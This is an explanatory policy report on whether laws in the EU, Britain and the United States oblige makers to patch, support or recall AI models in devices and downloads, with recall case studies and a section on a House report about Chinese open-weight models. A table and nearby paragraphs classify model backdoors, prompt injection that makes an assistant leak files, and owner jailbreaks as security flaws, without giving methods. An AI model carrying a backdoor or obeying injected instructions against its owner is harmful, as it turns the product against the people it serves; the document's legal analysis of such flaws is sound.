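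Few household models will count as high-risk, because AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrows "safety component" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes AI used only for convenience, user assistance or better performance. A model that keeps a lift door from closing on someone could be covered, while a phone's writing assistant is not. The amendment also took machinery out of the full high-risk regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the new text, explains that equivalent requirements are due to be added to machinery law by August 2028.

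Two new rules now apply to small models. Since 2 December 2026, generative systems on sale before August have had to mark their output as artificial, and AI that makes sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent, has been banned, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. The ban can apply even to a system with a lawful purpose, if it foreseeably produces such images and its provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions.

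The bans come closest to a legal duty to repair a model after release. If people get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it distributed the system. The European Union gives open-source release as an example of a factor to consider. Under the text, the assessment of precautions also depends on whether people can defeat them "without significant technical modification". A developer could argue that fine-tuning is a significant modification and that nobody can correct a file already on someone else's laptop.

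### Rules written for data centres

Most AI rules assume that an identifiable company runs the model and can monitor it. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reviews the literature on what happens when that assumption fails. European regulators would probably not detect a locally run model derived from a high-risk one made outside the EU. China controls access to foreign websites, but a model can be brought in with one download or memory stick and then works offline. To check how people use such models, authorities would have to monitor personal computers, which Sokhansanj considers impractical and a violation of individual rights.

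Licences don't fill the gap. Many developers' licences forbid uses such as fraud or disinformation, but Sokhansanj doubts that courts would enforce these terms, partly because weights may not qualify for copyright. Companies usually enforce such terms by cutting off a customer's access, which they can't do once the model has been downloaded. The original licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but nobody had a practical way to check whether they did.

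The review proposes voluntary rules, with incentives to follow them. Communities of developers and users would set standards, and owners could run optional safety software that they configure themselves. Developers and users who took specified precautions would get a "safe harbour", protecting them from liability for harm they couldn't reasonably have foreseen or prevented. Ohio already offers similar protection to organisations that suffer a data breach despite reasonable security. Critics say such laws can give powerful companies blanket immunity.

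These ideas suit well-meaning owners and hobbyist developers but do little about owners who want the harmful behaviour. The review also barely covers support periods or abandoned hardware. "Invisible" is too strong a word for models that ship inside a product, because regulators know who makes Chrome and who sells a given phone, and they can impose duties on those companies without inspecting anyone's computer.

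### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) does this for most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Separate laws cover cars and medical devices. The Act takes effect in stages:

- Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround.
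- From 11 December 2027, they must also sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep an inventory of components and fix vulnerabilities without delay, normally with free security updates. Where appropriate, updates must install automatically unless the owner opts out.

The support period must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product, and it must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. Makers must tell buyers at the time of purchase when support ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or until support ends if that is later.

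National authorities can order a maker to fix, withdraw or recall a product, and fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. "Recall" here means getting the product back from its users, which works for a TV box but makes little sense for a download.

The largest gap is that products sold before 11 December 2027 are subject to the reporting duties but not to the support requirements, unless somebody substantially modifies them later. Almost no phone, camera or TV box now in use will therefore get the five-year guarantee. Since June 2025, an EU ecodesign rule has required operating-system updates for new phones and tablets to remain available for five years after the maker stops selling the model, but it could be read as applying only to updates the maker chooses to issue.

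The Act places much lighter demands on open-source developers. It doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Foundations that support such software for commercial use have limited duties and face no fines. A company that puts an open component in its product must check the component and handle its vulnerabilities. A phone maker that ships an open-weight model would therefore be responsible for it, while a volunteer who uploads a quantized copy generally would not. Some open-weight models may not qualify as open-source, because their licences restrict use.

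### Whether a flaw in the weights is a vulnerability

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. It neither mentions nor excludes weights. How it applies probably depends on the kind of flaw, though no court has settled the question:

| Flaw in a built-in model | Probably a vulnerability? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Yes | An outsider can trigger it against the owner |
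| Prompt injection that makes an assistant leak files | Yes | An outsider uses the product against its owner |
| Jailbreak by the owner | Doubtful | The owner agrees to it and the victim is someone else |
| Flattery or bad advice | No | Nobody is attacking the product |

The 24-hour reporting rule covers only exploitation without the system owner's permission, so it also excludes jailbreaks by owners. The law therefore addresses takeovers much better than misuse or shared failures.

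Prompt injection is a harder problem because no language model reliably resists it. Read literally, the Act's requirement that products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities would rule out any assistant with access to email. Makers will presumably answer that the Act ties its requirements to a risk assessment, and that filters and limits on tools reduce the risk enough. That reading seems sensible, since nobody can yet fully prevent prompt injection, but regulators will then have to decide how much protection is enough.

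The EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems explicitly name poisoned training data, poisoned models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the two overlap.

The Cyber Resilience Act's coverage is least certain for a model file published by itself. The Act defines software as computer code, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that includes a file of numbers that does nothing until another program loads it.

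### Britain and the United States

Britain's rules for connected products came into force on 29 April 2024. Makers can't use universal default passwords, must explain how to report a security problem and must publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum length for that period, so a maker can comply by publishing a very short one, but it can't shorten the period later. Authorities can stop sales, order a recall and impose fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

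The British rules cover phones, cameras and TV boxes but exempt most laptops and desktop computers, the machines most likely to run a capable local model. An update that corrects a built-in model's weights could count as a security update. But the rules concern how long updates will continue and don't set a deadline for fixing any particular flaw.

The United States has no general law requiring updates for consumer devices. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its promises or treats customers unfairly, but many companies make no promises about updates. In 2024 the agency's staff searched makers' websites for the support periods of 184 connected products and couldn't find one for 163 of them. A federal security label for connected products is voluntary. California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since 2020, but it doesn't set a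 support period.

American law is much stricter where a flaw can injure someone. Makers of connected medical devices must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities before they can sell a new device. Carmakers must fix safety defects, including those in software, free of charge. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars over weaknesses in its Autopilot driver-assistance system and corrected them with an update over the internet. A flaw in the weights of a model that steers a car could also be a safety defect, because the legal test is whether the car is unreasonably dangerous, whatever the technical cause.

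| Law | Support period | If the maker closes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for ordinary small models | None | No successor has to fix the model |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Usually at least five years, for products sold from December 2027 | The maker must warn authorities and, where possible, users before it closes |
| UK connected-product rules | Whatever the maker publishes | The published promise may be worthless |
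| US consumer law | None in general | Owners have little remedy |
| US rules for cars and medical devices | Depends on the product and the defect | Duties may survive on paper without money to carry them out |

None of these laws requires another company to take over the fixes when a maker closes. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, importers and distributors who learn of the closure must also pass on the warning, but a shop can't write or sign new firmware. When the electric-car maker Fisker went bankrupt in 2024, its customers formed an association to help keep their cars' software and spare parts available, but owners of $55 TV boxes are unlikely to do the same.

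### Three recalls

A law can require a recall, but the recall's success depends on finding the products and getting people to act. Three recalls show how much help it takes to do both.

Samsung launched the Galaxy Note 7 phone in August 2016 and began recalling it two weeks later because batteries were catching fire. Some replacement phones caught fire too, so Samsung ended production in October and offered refunds or exchanges. The US government banned the phone from aircraft. By December Samsung had recovered more than 93% of the phones in the United States. It then issued an update that stopped the remaining ones from charging.

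The mobile carrier Verizon at first refused to send that update, because customers with no other phone might need theirs in an emergency, but it relented in January 2017. By then Samsung had recovered about 96% of the roughly 3 million phones sold worldwide, leaving about 120,000. If a recall of one billion devices recovered the same share, 40 million would remain.

In July 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet. Owners could install new software from a USB stick the company mailed them, download it, or visit a dealer. Security experts disliked the sticks because criminals could mail fake ones. The fastest protection came from Sprint, whose mobile network connected the cars. Sprint blocked the route the researchers had used, and owners didn't have to do anything. As a rough guide to how many owners don't act when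 they have to, about a quarter of vehicles in American recalls typically go unrepaired, though the share for this recall may differ.

A pacemaker recall in August 2017 affected about 465,000 patients in the United States. The devices, made by Abbott's St. Jude Medical business, had flaws that could let a nearby attacker change their settings or drain the battery. Clinics could fix a pacemaker without removing it by installing new firmware, which took about three minutes, while the device kept pacing the heart in a backup mode.

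Based on earlier updates, Abbott estimated a 0.003% chance that the update would cause a complete loss of function, which would affect about 14 patients if all 465,000 had it. There were no known attacks on patients. The FDA and Abbott therefore advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors at the next regular visit. Some could reasonably decline, so a low completion rate would not by itself have meant that the recall had failed.

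| | What helped | What a downloaded model lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Note 7 | Visible danger, refunds, and carriers that could reach every active phone | A sale to refund and a company that can switch it off |
| Jeep | Vehicle registers, dealers and a single mobile network to block | A register of owners and a connection it depends on |
| Pacemaker | Serial numbers, medical records and regular appointments | A record of who has which version |

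People can also copy a downloaded model, so someone who deletes it, unlike someone who returns a phone, may still have a backup or may have passed it on. Recalling models built into phones is more like recalling the Note 7, since the vendor or carrier can reach most of them. But owners have much less reason to cooperate when the flaw doesn't cause anything as noticeable as smoke.

### The House report on Chinese models

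Some companies would find it hard to trace the models they themselves use. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It compares these models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace.

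According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the warning was that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The report's foreword, however, uses "years" for earlier technology such as the Huawei equipment, and says that replacing models built from Chinese ones can take "months of work". It also argues that such models are much harder to trace than equipment, because companies can adapt and rename them without disclosing where they came from.

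The evidence from the companies supports the shorter estimate. The food-delivery company DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. It told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, and that it could move most other uses almost immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But DoorDash has engineers who know where those models are. Airbnb runs the Alibaba Qwen models it uses for customer support on American servers, where it can replace each one centrally.

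A model becomes harder to trace the further it gets from its original developer. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an outside developer identified the underlying model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found that Hugging Face had more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen by March 2026. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or had a current contract with one, so no supplier would be obliged to send them a fix.

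The report's 12 recommendations include an inventory for AI models, a standard for recording where models come from, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The inventory would be useful whichever country a model came from. The ban would affect agencies, contractors and utilities, but not a copy of Qwen on a home computer. Replacing Chinese models with American ones also wouldn't fix the maintenance problem, because a company can neglect an American model just as easily.

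### Longer support and what it would cost

Requiring longer support is the most direct way to reduce the number of abandoned devices. If makers sell the same number of devices every year, people use each one for *L* years and the maker supports it for *S* years, the share in use without support is:

unsupported share = 1 − *S*/*L*

If people keep devices for eight years, three years of support leaves 62.5% of those in use unsupported, five years leaves 37.5%, and seven leaves 12.5%. A fixed minimum of five years would therefore leave many long-lived products exposed, which is a good argument for enforcing the EU's rule that support should match expected use. These figures hold only if makers deliver the updates and stay in business.

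The main objection to long mandatory support is its cost, which is higher per device for small makers. Suppose it takes $1 million a year to maintain one product's software and model. A company with 10 million devices in use pays 10 cents per device each year, while one with 20,000 pays $50. Long mandatory support could drive small makers out of the market or encourage them to close a subsidiary to avoid paying for it. It would also encourage monoculture by favouring a few large vendors. Makers could lower the cost by sharing software and maintenance, but their devices would then have the same flaws.

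Old hardware limits what support can achieve. For example, a safer model may need more memory than a phone with 4 GB has. A sensible law would let the maker meet its duty by switching off the dangerous function, perhaps with partial compensation, instead of requiring it to provide a working replacement for the device's whole life.

### Making someone pay for missing fixes

Liability could give makers a reason to do more than the minimum. A new EU directive on defective products covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A maker can be liable for harm caused by the lack of a security update that was within its control to supply. If the maker is outside the EU, an injured person can usually claim against the importer or the maker's representative. This partly solves the problem of companies that have closed, provided that someone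 in the supply chain still exists and can pay.

The directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would give little help to someone defrauded by an email from a local model, or to the owner of a website knocked offline by a botnet of TV boxes. An injured person may also struggle to prove which company introduced a flaw when many brands use the same base model. The EU considered a separate AI liability law but withdrew the proposal in 2025, as Sokhansanj notes.

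Open-source developers fear that people who earn nothing from their work would be held liable. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that sells a product containing it remains liable. The company seems the right party to hold liable, because it chose the component, earns money from it and controls the updates. However, when a person downloads a free model and runs it at home, nobody is liable for updating it. Making the original developer liable would probably reduce the number of open models without fixing the old copies.

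Governments could collect a small charge on each new device to maintain products whose makers no longer exist. A 50-cent charge on 100 million devices a year would raise $50 million, enough to maintain 50 products at $1 million each. That would cover only the most common or dangerous ones. The EU directive already lets member states set up schemes to compensate people when no liable company remains, but compensation leaves the devices unpatched.

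A repair fund would also need makers' signing keys and source code, so makers would have to leave these with a trusted third party before they closed. The Cyber Resilience Act's preamble encourages makers to consider releasing source code after support ends, but does not require it. As with stop commands, it would be safer for several organisations to share control of each key.

Owners may object to compulsory fixes because they prefer an older model that works offline, answers questions the new one refuses, or runs software that an update would break. Vendors have also removed features through updates, and requiring owners to install updates would give vendors more power to do this. Overriding the owner is easiest to justify when the device is attacking other people, and hardest when the only person at risk is the owner, who has been told about the risk. For most on-device models, automatic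 updates with a way to opt out are a reasonable compromise. Regulators could reserve compulsory disabling for models that seriously endanger others, and give owners notice and a right of appeal when time allows.
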